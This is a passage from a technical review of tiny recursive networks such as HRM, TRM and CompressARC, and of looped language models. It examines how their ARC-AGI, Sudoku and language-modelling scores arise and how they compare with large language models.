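Sampling many runs is therefore a form of search, and most of its success comes from puzzles that the network could already solve with some luck. Unlike the extra repetitions on large mazes, it doesn't extend a procedure to longer problems. It also adds no depth, since a hundred runs of 16 steps use a hundred times as much computation as one run but apply no more layers in sequence.

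## What do the ARC-AGI scores show about abstraction?

In ARC-AGI, unlike Sudoku, each task has its own rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the benchmark's defining feature is that nobody should be able to prepare for a task in advance. The tasks assume only basic ideas such as objects, simple topology and elementary arithmetic. HRM and TRM score well for their size, but they learn the rules of the test tasks during training, so their scores may not show that a network can infer an abstract rule from two or three examples.

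### How a network learns a task

A person solving an ARC-AGI task studies the demonstration pairs and then turns to the test input. HRM and TRM never receive a task in this form. Their developers turn each demonstration pair into a separate training example. The network receives the first grid and an identifier for the task, and must produce the second grid. It looks up a vector of 512 numbers for the identifier and combines it with the input. Training adjusts these vectors along with the network's weights.

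The developers also make up to 1,000 altered copies of each task by rotating, reflecting and recolouring its grids, and they give every copy its own identifier. Suppose a task's rule is to turn every 3 into a 5, where the digits stand for colours. In copy B, 7 replaces 3 and 2 replaces 5:

```
 identifier    input      output
 A             3 0 3      5 0 5
 A             0 3 0      0 5 0
 B             7 0 7      2 0 2
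 B             0 7 0      0 2 0

 A (test)      3 3 0      ?
 B (test)      7 7 0      ?
```

A network that has learned the rule returns 5 5 0 for version A and 2 2 0 for version B. Reversing B's colour change turns 2 2 0 into 5 5 0, so both versions produce the same grid. With about 1,000 versions, the most common grid becomes the first answer and the second most common becomes the second answer.

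According to Neri and colleagues, the training data for ARC-AGI-1 contain 3,988 pairs from 960 tasks, which copying expands to about 3.6 million examples. The tasks are the 400 training tasks, the 400 evaluation tasks and 160 tasks from ConceptARC, a similar collection. The test consists of the 419 test inputs from the 400 evaluation tasks.

Neri and colleagues count 6.8 million parameters in TRM's network and another 449 million in its table of identifier vectors. The usual figure of 7 million leaves the table out. Each vector has 512 numbers, so the table holds about 876,000 identifiers, or roughly 900 per task. The table adds almost no computation, because each run uses only one of its rows, but it gives the system a lot of room outside the shared weights to store what differs between tasks.

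### Training on the evaluation tasks

ARC Prize doesn't regard training on the demonstration pairs from evaluation tasks as leakage, because the benchmark supplies those pairs so that a solver can work out the rule. The score depends only on the test inputs, whose answers the network never receives in training. A network that had only memorised the demonstration pairs would fail, because the test grids are different.

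A serious limitation of the method is that it can't handle a task that was absent from training. Such a task has no trained identifier, and the test grid alone doesn't show the rule. For example, nothing in 3 3 0 indicates that the 3s should become 5s. A language model can read a new task's demonstrations in its prompt, but HRM and TRM have to train on them first. When ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden tasks, it therefore had to train and test the model in a single run, which took more than nine hours for 100 tasks.

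Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that earlier versions of HRM received the demonstrations as input instead of identifiers. They said this worked well on larger collections of similar tasks, but they chose identifiers because these did significantly better on ARC-AGI, which has few examples. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments.

### Scores on public and hidden tasks

The public scores below come from the models' developers and are based on up to two attempts per test input. The other columns give ARC Prize's measurements, with the cost per task.

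| Model | ARC-AGI-1, public | ARC-AGI-1, measured by ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-2, public | ARC-AGI-2, measured by ARC Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 40.3% | 32% ($1.48) | 5.0% | 2% ($1.68) |
| TRM | 44.6% | 40% ($1.76) | 7.8% | 6.2% ($2.10) |
| Glass and colleagues' one-state model | 50.0% | – | 8.3% | – |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues' model | 59.5% | – | 11.7% | – |

ARC Prize tested HRM on its semi-private sets, whose tasks are not available online. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, with a standard error of nearly 5 points because the set had only 100 tasks. ARC Prize describes the drop from HRM's score on the public tasks as on the high side of normal variation, and says that a model overfitted to those tasks might have fallen to 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 2%, or two or three of 120 tasks, which ARC Prize does not count as meaningful progress. At least two ordinary people with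 no special training had solved each ARC-AGI-2 task.

ARC Prize also trained TRM using the published code and recipe, and got slightly lower scores than Jolicoeur-Martineau did. HRM's costs include both training and answering, so they are a poor guide to the cost of a single answer.

The newer models score clearly higher on ARC-AGI-1, though part of the gain may come from longer training. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained their 13.6-million-parameter model for 300,000 epochs, while TRM was trained for 100,000. But Glass and colleagues used the same number of epochs as TRM, and their model passed TRM's published score about halfway through training.

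The ranking on ARC-AGI-2 is much less certain, because one task is worth 0.8 points and results vary between laboratories. TRM scored 7.8% in Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests but only 2.5% when Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained it. Gao and colleagues report 16.0% for URM with a single attempt, which would put it well ahead of every model in the table. Shakhvalieva and colleagues got 5.8% from their version of URM, which had two layers instead of four.

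### What the scores depend on

ARC Prize retrained HRM on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, leaving out the 400 training tasks and ConceptARC. The public score fell from 41%, ARC Prize's figure for the full model, to 31%. HRM therefore kept about three quarters of its score without more than half the tasks. This is surprising if HRM accumulates general concepts, because the benchmark's designers wrote the training tasks to teach the basic ideas that the evaluation tasks require. However, HRM can still learn things from one evaluation task that help with another, so the 31% isn't purely the result of learning each task separately.

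Altered copies of the tasks matter more in training than in voting. ARC Prize found that 300 copies per task did almost as well as 1,000, and that even 30 came within 4% of the best score. A model trained with many copies lost relatively little when fewer were used in voting. The copies also give the network human knowledge about the benchmark. Developers recolour and rotate the grids on the assumption that a task's rule stays the same when its colours or orientation change, so the network doesn't have to learn this without help.

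*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* examines the TRM that ARC Prize trained. The tests used the 400 public evaluation tasks and counted only the first answer:

| Identifier | Versions of each test input | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000, with voting | 40.00% |
| Correct | Original only | 29.25% |
| Same blank identifier for every task | 1,000, with voting | 0.00% |
| Random wrong identifier | 1,000, with voting | 0.00% |

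Running one TRM on a thousand versions of a puzzle and voting on the answers adds 10.75 points, or 43 tasks. This is an important part of its score, much as repeated runs are on Sudoku.

Voting still fails to select many correct answers that the network produces. Gao and colleagues found that TRM's top answer was correct on 40.0% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but the correct grid was among its 1,000 most common answers on 64.4%. For URM the figures were 53.8% and 85.1%. A program can check a finished Sudoku grid against the rules, but in ARC-AGI the solver has to find the rule, so there is no equivalent check. Testing the network on the demonstration pairs wouldn't help much either, since it has already trained on them.

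TRM should score zero with a wrong identifier, because only the right identifier gives the network information about the rule. A person who saw only the test input would fail too. These scores show that TRM can't recognise a task from its test grid, but they don't show that it has memorised the answers. A more informative test would check whether a wrong identifier makes the network apply the other task's rule. If it does, the identifier of a task that turns 3s into 8s should produce 8 8 0 in the example above.

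Recursion at test time made much less difference than voting. The same TRM was within about two points of its final score after one recursion step. Running it for six steps, instead of the four used in training, did not improve the score further.

An ordinary single-pass network can also get a substantial score on ARC-AGI-1. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' eight-layer control solved 33.5% of the tasks with two attempts, more than half their recursive model's score. On Sudoku and mazes, the same kind of control scored less than a fifth as high as the recursive model. Identifiers, altered copies and voting evidently help a lot on ARC-AGI-1 even without recursion. Wang and colleagues' single-pass network scored only 21.0%, so the result also depends heavily on how the control is trained.

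This still leaves a gap of 26 points, or about 104 tasks. The recursive model does about 48 times as much computation per run, so the gap doesn't show that shared layers are better than distinct ones. Gao and colleagues compared the two at equal depth, and shared layers scored about 16 points higher, which is better evidence. On ARC-AGI-2, the control solved 2 tasks and the recursive model solved 14.

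### A network for each task

Liao and Gu went further in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025). For each task, their system, CompressARC, trains a new, randomly initialised network of only 76,000 parameters on that task alone. It has no separate search procedure for trying out different rules.

CompressARC uses the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best explanation of some data is the one that gives the shortest description of it, counting both the rule and anything the rule fails to predict. A 10×10 grid with a blue border takes 100 entries if you list every cell, but a short instruction can describe it. Training looks for a short description of all the task's known grids. If that description captures the rule, it also implies the missing output.

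According to *ARC Prize 2025*, CompressARC solves 4% of ARC-AGI-2 and 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, where it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM trained on ARC-AGI for around three days on four H100s, which are much faster data-centre GPUs. That is about 43 GPU-minutes for each of the 400 evaluation tasks. TRM solves about twice as many ARC-AGI-1 tasks as CompressARC, but it doesn't take less compute to train.

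CompressARC shows that a learner can solve about a fifth of the tasks without experience of other tasks, if its design contains suitable assumptions. Some of these assumptions are in the network's structure, which respects symmetries of the grids. ARC Prize suspects that HRM would also score about 21% if it trained on one task at a time. If so, about half of HRM's 41% would come from each task's own demonstrations and the other half from training on many tasks together. But ARC Prize did not have time to run this experiment, and the two networks are so different that CompressARC's score is a poor guide to how HRM would do.

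*ARC Prize 2025* describes HRM, TRM and CompressARC as fitting a network to a task "using only examples of that task", but only CompressARC strictly does so. HRM and TRM each fit one network to hundreds of tasks at once, and the drop from 41% to 31% suggests that the extra tasks help.

### Recursive networks in the 2025 competition

The ARC Prize 2025 competition gave awards for the ideas in papers separately from its awards for scores on hidden tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau's TRM paper won the $50,000 first prize for papers, out of 90 submissions, and Liao and Gu's paper came third.

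The contest for the highest score drew 1,455 teams. The winner, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.20 per task, but no one won the grand prize. NVARC lists three main components: an improved TRM, a system for generating synthetic training data, and an improved version of the 2024 winning entry. NVIDIA, where both team members work, describes the entry as a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, so the 24.03% is not the score of a tiny network.

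*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* is a better guide to what TRM could do under the competition's limits. TRM's usual training from scratch would have taken far more computation than the rules allowed, so the entry started from a TRM already trained on 1,280 public tasks, for more than 700,000 weight updates over 48 hours on four H100s. This model scored 10% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set. During the competition, it trained on the new tasks' demonstrations for only 12,500 more updates and scored 6.67% on the semi-private set, or eight tasks out of 120.

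### A learned program or an abstract rule?

According to ARC Prize, gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights, encodes a program for each task in the network. The program is implicit because the network outputs only a grid, not the rule. A more ambitious interpretation is that the network has learned abstract concepts it can combine to handle a new task.

Most of the evidence favours ARC Prize's explanation. HRM keeps most of its score when it trains only on the tasks it will be tested on, and CompressARC gets a fair score when it trains on one task at a time. But ARC Prize goes too far when it describes most of HRM's performance as "memorizing solutions to the specific tasks". The network has to produce the right output for a grid it has never trained on, so it must have generalised beyond the very few demonstrations it was given.

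HRM and TRM generalise during training, when gradient descent finds the rule over many thousands of weight updates. The finished network then applies that rule. *ARC Prize 2025* takes its definition of general intelligence from François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, who emphasised how efficiently a system acquires new skills. HRM and TRM do poorly by that standard because they train on hundreds of altered copies of each task, while people can work out the rule from the original two or three pairs.

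*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* proposes something in between, where the identifier might act as a key that retrieves a task's program and the shared network as an interpreter that can run any such program. If the interpreter were general enough, learning a new task would require training only a new identifier. The competition entry is some evidence against this, because it reached its 6.67% by retraining the whole network rather than just the identifiers. At least some of what TRM needs for a new task seems to lie in the shared weights.

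The same entry also provides the best evidence that learning carries over between tasks. Adapting to the new tasks took less than 2% as many updates as the original training, so the network probably learned something reusable from the earlier tasks. That could be general concepts or simpler skills, such as copying a grid or finding its edges. More practice on old tasks may not add much, since *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports no clear benefit from adding Re-ARC, a collection of newly generated examples of existing ARC tasks.

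Outside ARC-AGI, Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained a single 27-million-parameter model on arithmetic, Sudoku, mazes and the Game of Life together. It solved 28% of the arithmetic problems, almost no Game of Life cases, and no Sudokus or mazes. The run stopped after 300 of 2,000 planned epochs, so longer training might have helped.

The most direct test of abstraction is to give a recursive network the demonstrations of a completely new task as input, without changing its weights. Neri and colleagues built small versions of HRM and TRM that work this way. The HRM version solved none of 80 development tasks, although it got about 73% of cells right. The TRM version solved one of 400 evaluation tasks in one of its four runs. But their models with ordinary identifiers also solved almost nothing, so these failures may reflect too little training. HRM's developers got better results with demonstrations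 as input when they had more tasks to train on, so a larger version of this test is worth running.

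## Does repetition replace depth in language models?

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some predictions depend on rules, such as those of grammar or arithmetic, but many depend on names, dates and other facts that the model must store in its weights. Language is therefore a harder test for shared layers than Sudoku, where one procedure works for every puzzle.

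### What one repeat is worth

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* compares shared and distinct layers at an effective depth of 20 across 116 training runs on web text. The middle layers are either all distinct or a shared block that runs 2, 4 or 8 times. The runs cover a range of widths and six compute budgets, the largest about 50 times the smallest.

The measure is the loss on new text. For each token, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and lower is better. At every budget, the best looped models had a higher loss than the best ordinary ones:

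| Runs of the shared block | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss | 0.03–0.06 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.09–0.12 |

An extra loss of 0.06 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 6% less probability. The gap remained when two models were trained with about 20 times the largest of these compute budgets. The one that ran a shared block four times had a loss 0.061 higher than the other.

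To express this as the value of a repeat, the study fits one formula to all 116 runs:

L = E + A(N_once + r^φ N_rec)^(−α) + B D^(−β)

L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the shared block, and r is how often the block runs. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ is new. If φ is 0, then r^φ is 1 and the repeats add nothing. If φ is 1, a block that runs four times counts as four distinct blocks.

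The best fit is φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. A shared block that runs four times therefore counts as about 1.9 times its size (4^0.46), but takes four times the computation. With eight runs, it counts as 2.6 times its size.

Suppose an ordinary model has 20 layers of 50 million parameters each, or 1 billion in total. The version with four runs has eight distinct layers, four that run once and four in the shared block that runs four times. It has about 410 million parameters, including a small layer that feeds the encoded input back into the loop. By the formula, it is equivalent to 4 + 1.9 × 4 = 11.6 ordinary layers, or about 580 million parameters. It should match the loss of a 580-million-parameter ordinary model trained on the same text, but it takes as much compute to train as the 1-billion-parameter one.

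Other designs and training methods give different values of φ. Like HRM and TRM, many looped language models calculate gradients through only some of their repeats. When the study kept gradients for only the last half of the repeats, training took about 30% less compute per token, which left compute to train on more text. The loss fell, but so did φ, from 0.45 (the baseline for the four smaller budgets used in this test) to 0.38. The models improved because they trained on more text, even though each repeat had become less useful.

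Hyperconnections had the opposite effect. They keep several parallel versions of the state (two here) and learn how to mix them between repeats. This raised φ to 0.65, so four runs of the block count as a block about 2.5 times its size. However, the ordinary models didn't have hyperconnections, so the comparison may slightly favor the looped models.

### Stored facts and reasoning

Average loss doesn't show whether a model is bad at recalling facts or bad at reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues tested recall and reasoning separately. They trained a 24-layer model with 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, along with looped models of the same effective depth. The table gives average scores in per cent, except for perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

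| Distinct layers × runs | Perplexity | Facts from memory | Questions about a given passage | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 × 3 | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 6 × 4 | 8.42 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The reasoning primitives are small tests of whether a model can follow a rule. For example, if a = 1, b = 2, c = a and d = b, what is d? The more layers share weights, the better the models do on these tests and the worse they do at recalling facts. Scores on maths word problems show no clear trend.

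Saunshi and colleagues also trained a model with 24 distinct layers and a penalty that pushed the weights of each four-layer block towards those of the next. Its perplexity was almost unchanged at 7.38, but its scores rose to 57.2% on the primitives and 36.4% on the maths problems, and its recall of facts improved slightly. A model may therefore benefit from near-repetition while keeping the storage capacity of separate layers. However, a weaker penalty lowered the score on the primitives to 42.5%, so differences of several points may be partly due to chance.

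*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* used similar tests, but measured the loss on the correct answers. In its largest pair of models, the looped model, with four runs, had a higher loss than the unlooped one by 0.081 on facts, 0.050 on questions about a passage and 0.028 on maths problems. On reasoning primitives its loss was 0.005 lower, which is too little to matter. The tasks come in the same order as in Saunshi and colleagues' results, but here looping only matched the unlooped model on reasoning. These models were trained on at most 47 billion tokens, so they may have been too weak to show an advantage.

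In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured storage directly by training small models, with 1 to 40 million parameters, to memorise invented biographies of up to 500,000 people. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. This is expected from the counting limit, since repeating layers adds no weights in which to store facts.

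Their arithmetic test favoured looping. The networks had to evaluate nested expressions, with all results taken modulo 23, without writing down any intermediate steps. Each trained on expressions up to a maximum length, and these were its accuracies at that length:

| Distinct layers × runs | Length 10 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
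| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

All four networks apply 12 layers. The training program generated expressions as it went, so overfitting to a small set of examples can't explain why the networks with more distinct layers did badly at length 24. They may have needed more training to learn the same operation separately in different layers.

### Ouro and Huginn

Zhu and colleagues also built Ouro, a pair of looped language models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The smaller one has 1.4 billion parameters and runs its 24 layers four times. It scored lower than Qwen3 4B, an ordinary model with nearly three times as many parameters, on MMLU, a broad exam that relies heavily on factual knowledge (67.4% to 73.2%). But it scored higher than Qwen3 4B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems (78.9% to 72.9%), and on the harder MATH500 (82.4% to 59.6%).

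This looks like the same split between facts and reasoning, but the two models also learned from different text. Ouro's later training included many questions with worked solutions, and Zhu and colleagues had no version of Ouro with 96 distinct layers for comparison. Running Ouro's 1.4 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation per token as running 5.6 billion once, so Ouro saves memory compared with the 4-billion-parameter model, but not computation.

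Ouro doesn't benefit from running for longer than it did in training. Zhu and colleagues started with eight runs, but the loss became unstable and they reduced the number to four. They later trained a version of the larger, 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro to write out its reasoning. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics contest, it scored as follows:

| Runs at test time | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
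|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 64.7% | 56.3% | 39.0% |

The low score with one run shows that the model needs the repeated runs, much as an ordinary model would fail if it stopped after a quarter of its layers. The drop in score after three runs resembles the overthinking seen in some maze and chess networks.

Huginn, an earlier looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, repeats a core of four layers. According to Le and colleagues, its developers varied the number of repeats during training, gave feedback only on the last repeat and calculated gradients through at most eight. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for Huginn of 31.4% on MMLU and 34.6% on GSM8K, less than half of Ouro's. Huginn's training used 0.8 trillion tokens, about a tenth as many as Ouro's. Looping doesn't make up for a large difference in training, so we can learn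 little about its value by comparing finished models.

### When a model reads the same text repeatedly

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) compares shared and distinct layers on both fresh and repeated text, with training settings tuned for each design. One model runs its middle block twice. A control has the same depth and does the same calculations, but uses separate weights for the second pass.

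On fresh text, the model with shared weights needed 6% to 8% more compute to reach the same loss. The increase was small partly because the block ran only twice. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of runs, the best number was between one and two at every budget.

The looped model reached the same loss as a standard transformer with about 1.26 times less compute at the largest budget. The gain came from rescaling the model's state and adding the encoded input again between passes, not from looping. A transformer with this feature but no repeats needed 1.25 times less compute than the standard one. A study that compared only the looped and standard models could easily have credited the gain to repetition.

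The results were different when text was scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens. As the compute budget grew, the best number of loops, estimated from a fitted curve, rose from 1.4 to 6.7. At the largest budget, looping lowered the loss by 0.11 compared with using the same compute for a larger model without loops.

Larger models overfit repeated text, and developers usually counter this by increasing weight decay. Chen and colleagues tuned the weight decay of their ordinary models at every size. A model of fixed size with added loops still matched the best of them with 2.2 times less compute.

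Two further results suggest that the benefit here comes from sharing weights rather than from the added depth. Models with the same added depth but separate weights for each pass didn't beat the models without repeats. The best weight decay increased with the number of stored parameters but hardly changed with the number of loops, so running the same weights more often didn't seem to make overfitting worse.

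### HRM-Text

HRM-Text is an attempt by HRM's developers to adapt their puzzle model to language. It has 1 billion parameters in two 16-layer modules. In each cycle, the low-level module runs three times and the high-level module runs once. The model runs two cycles, for 128 layer applications per token. Gradients run through the last two module updates early in training and through the last five later. The model has no learned halting. Training took 46 hours on 16 H100 GPUs and cost about $1,500.

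Wang and colleagues also changed what the model learns from. They trained it only on questions and instructions with their answers, 40 billion distinct tokens in all, and counted errors only on the answers. They also let every part of a question draw on every other part, whereas most language models let each token use only the ones before it. They added these changes one at a time at equal training compute, with the following scores in per cent (DROP is a set of questions about passages that often require counting or arithmetic):

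| Model and training | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, trained on questions and answers | 40.6 | 38.2 | 48.4 |
| Errors counted only on answers | 47.7 | 54.2 | 69.8 |
| Whole question visible at once | 53.2 | 75.3 | 75.1 |
| HRM in place of the transformer | 60.7 | 82.2 | 84.5 |

The first two changes don't involve recursion, and they account for about three quarters of the gain on GSM8K. Switching to HRM still adds 7 to 9 points on each test, including the one that depends most on facts. This is consistent with the results on storage, because the transformer in the table also has only 1 billion parameters. To use the same compute, it processed 170 billion tokens, compared with 60 billion for HRM. If both learned from the same 40 billion tokens, the transformer went through them about four times and may have had little left to learn from them.

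An ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters is a better control, because it processed the same number of tokens as HRM with about the same training compute. A deep version of this transformer scored 77.0% on DROP, and a plain looped transformer with 1 billion parameters scored 76.2%, so simple repetition roughly matched the larger model. HRM scored higher than both, at 82.2%. But HRM runs more layers than its training compute suggests, because it skips the gradient calculation for three of its eight module updates. When it answers a question, it does about as much computation as a 4-billion-parameter model.

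TRM's main simplification, replacing two separate networks with one shared network, improved results on Sudoku but didn't carry over well to text. A TRM with 0.6 billion parameters scored 78.5% on GSM8K and an HRM of the same size scored 78.4%, but TRM used twice the training compute because each update ran all of its weights, while each HRM update ran half. At 1 billion parameters, with fewer repeats to keep the compute equal, TRM trained unstably and scored 67.6%.

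Wang and colleagues also report that HRM-Text competes with published models of 2 to 7 billion parameters that used at least 96 times as much training compute. That comparison is hard to interpret because the other models learned mostly from general text. The scores also depend heavily on how each group runs its tests. Wang and colleagues report a score of 22.4% for Ouro on the MATH benchmark, while Zhu and colleagues report 82.4% on MATH500, a 500-problem subset.

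*Mimir* (2026), a later model with the same architecture, has about 1.8 billion parameters. Its developers trained the first version on about 430 billion tokens, seven times as many as HRM-Text used, and then continued training on another dataset.

### Why text differs from Sudoku

The amount of training data per parameter explains much of the contrast. TRM's Sudoku network has 5 million parameters, and its 1,000 training puzzles contain 81,000 cells before reshuffling. That is about 60 parameters per cell, more than enough to memorise the puzzles, so removing weights can help. The smaller Ouro model was trained on about 5,500 tokens per parameter. It can memorise only a small part of that text, so removing weights takes away capacity it could have used. Chen and colleagues' repeated-text experiments were closer to Sudoku, with at most one distinct token per parameter, and sharing weights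 helped there too.

The kind of task also matters. Zhu and colleagues' arithmetic networks had an endless supply of new examples, yet the ones with the fewest distinct layers did best on long expressions. The same operations could solve every expression, so all of a shared block's training could go toward learning them. Biographies contain no comparable rule to reuse, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help a model work out another's. Ordinary text contains both kinds of material, so the same looped model can fall behind on facts while keeping up on reasoning.

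Wang and colleagues suggest using a compact recurrent network for reasoning and a separate store for facts. HRM-Text has no such store. The nearest evidence for their suggestion comes from Saunshi and colleagues, whose model with 24 similar but distinct layers improved on reasoning without losing factual recall.

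## Do tiny recursive networks outperform large language models?

HRM and TRM became famous for beating language models thousands of times their size. In 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that TRM outscored most of them on ARC-AGI "with less than 0.01% of the parameters". Language models have since moved far ahead on ARC-AGI. On Sudoku and mazes, the published comparisons are between a network trained for one puzzle and general models that had no such training.

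### The original scores

The TRM paper gives these results, with two attempts per task on ARC-AGI and the best version of TRM for each benchmark:

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | not public | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 0.7% |
| o3-mini (high) | not public | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.5% | 3.0% |
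| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not public | – | – | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Custom system using Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |

The scores for DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini come from the HRM paper. All three wrote out a chain of thought but solved no Sudokus or mazes. On ARC-AGI, TRM beat four of the language models, but Grok 4 already scored well above it.

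The ARC-AGI columns probably flatter TRM a little. Its scores come from public tasks, while DeepSeek R1's 1.3% is identical to the score that ARC Prize measured on hidden ones. ARC Prize's own score for TRM was a little lower than the published one. It compares as follows with some of the language models that ARC Prize had tested by June 2025:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.3% | $0.08 |
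| Gemini 2.5 Pro (preview) | 3.8% | $0.81 |
| TRM | 6.2% | $2.10 |
| o3 (high) | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 8.6% | $1.93 |

TRM's score of 6.2% was within one task of o3's, but TRM cost two and a half times as much. Claude Opus 4 scored higher than both. TRM's cost presumably includes training on the tasks, as HRM's did. The TRM paper's table includes neither o3 nor Claude Opus 4. TRM's score was still remarkable for a network of 7 million parameters.

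### ARC-AGI in late 2026

Language models then improved quickly at about the same price. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports 52.9% for GPT-5.2 at $1.90 per task, and says human participants received $5 per task plus an attendance fee.

By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, both on hidden tasks (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored more than 90% on both benchmarks at a negligible cost per task. The highest scores mentioned earlier for small recursive networks are 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2, both on public tasks.

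Language models now also do well on tightly limited hardware. The ARC Prize contest requires entries to run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the 2025 winner's 24.03%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. It uses a language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on four L4 GPUs, which are modest data-centre processors. Several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises the results. An explicit program's rule must be wrong if it fails on a demonstration pair, whereas checking TRM's rule on those pairs reveals little because TRM was trained on them.

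ARC-AGI-3 consists of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal interface and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. TRM couldn't play these games in its published form because it learns from correct output grids, which the games don't supply.

### What a score of zero means

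In September 2026, Shakhvalieva and colleagues reported another 0% on Sudoku, for Qwen3.6-27B, a newer language model with 27 billion parameters. They used the released model without further training on the puzzles. It also scored 0% on mazes, arithmetic problems with missing operations, and the Game of Life. An older model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, solved 0.2% of the mazes and 0.1% of the easier arithmetic problems.

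The arithmetic score is a reason for caution. A short problem of this kind might be

```
3 4 ? 5 ? 35
```

where each question mark stands for an operation on the two values before it. The answer is + and then ×, because (3 + 4) × 5 = 35. With three numbers there are only 16 possible answers, so even random guessing would solve some of these problems. The test may contain few this short, since they go up to eight numbers. Still, a score of exactly zero suggests that the model didn't understand the format, answered in a form that the scoring program rejected, or had no chance to work anything out. Shakhvalieva and colleagues don't give the prompt or say whether the model could reason in text first.

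If the language model had to answer directly, it couldn't use its main way of getting more depth. A language model passes each token through its layers once. Writing intermediate steps and reading them back lets it run those layers again on its own partial results, much as TRM does with its latent state. A model that writes the finished grid immediately has to settle the first blank cell in a single pass, even if that cell is the last one a person could deduce.

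A zero under these conditions shows that the model can't directly produce a complete answer in this puzzle format. It doesn't show how the model would do with time to reason, a program to run or some training on Sudokus. The same Qwen3.6-27B solved 36.25% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks with two attempts, slightly more than the 33.5% for the single-pass control, which had trained on those tasks' demonstrations. Some of the public tasks may have been in Qwen's training text, but its zeros elsewhere don't mean that it can't handle abstract puzzles.

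The 2025 zeros are harder to discount, because those models did reason in text. Claude 3.7's entry for Sudoku and mazes is labeled "8K", presumably a limit of about 8,000 tokens. That is about 100 tokens per Sudoku cell, which may be too few for puzzles that take so much trial and error. But it is only a guess that the token limit caused the zeros, and the models may simply have been bad at this kind of search.

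### Two very different tests

Even with a good prompt, the two kinds of model approach a Sudoku under very different conditions:

| | TRM | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the task | 1,000 solved puzzles, with up to 1,000 reshuffled copies of each | None specifically for the test |
| Input | One vector per cell, always in the same position | A text prompt |
| Output | Every cell at once, revised up to 16 times | One token at a time |
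| Working space | Latent state | Written reasoning, if the test allows it |
| Tools | None | Code, if the test allows it |
| Other abilities | None without new training | Translation, programming, answering questions and much else |

Jolicoeur-Martineau emphasises that a language model writes its answer in order, so a single wrong token can make the whole answer invalid, while TRM can revise any cell. This difference must matter when a language model answers directly, but one that reasons first can correct its mistakes before it writes the final grid. Writing in order doesn't rule out good results either, since a small transformer trained to work this way did very well on the 8×8 N-Queens boards.

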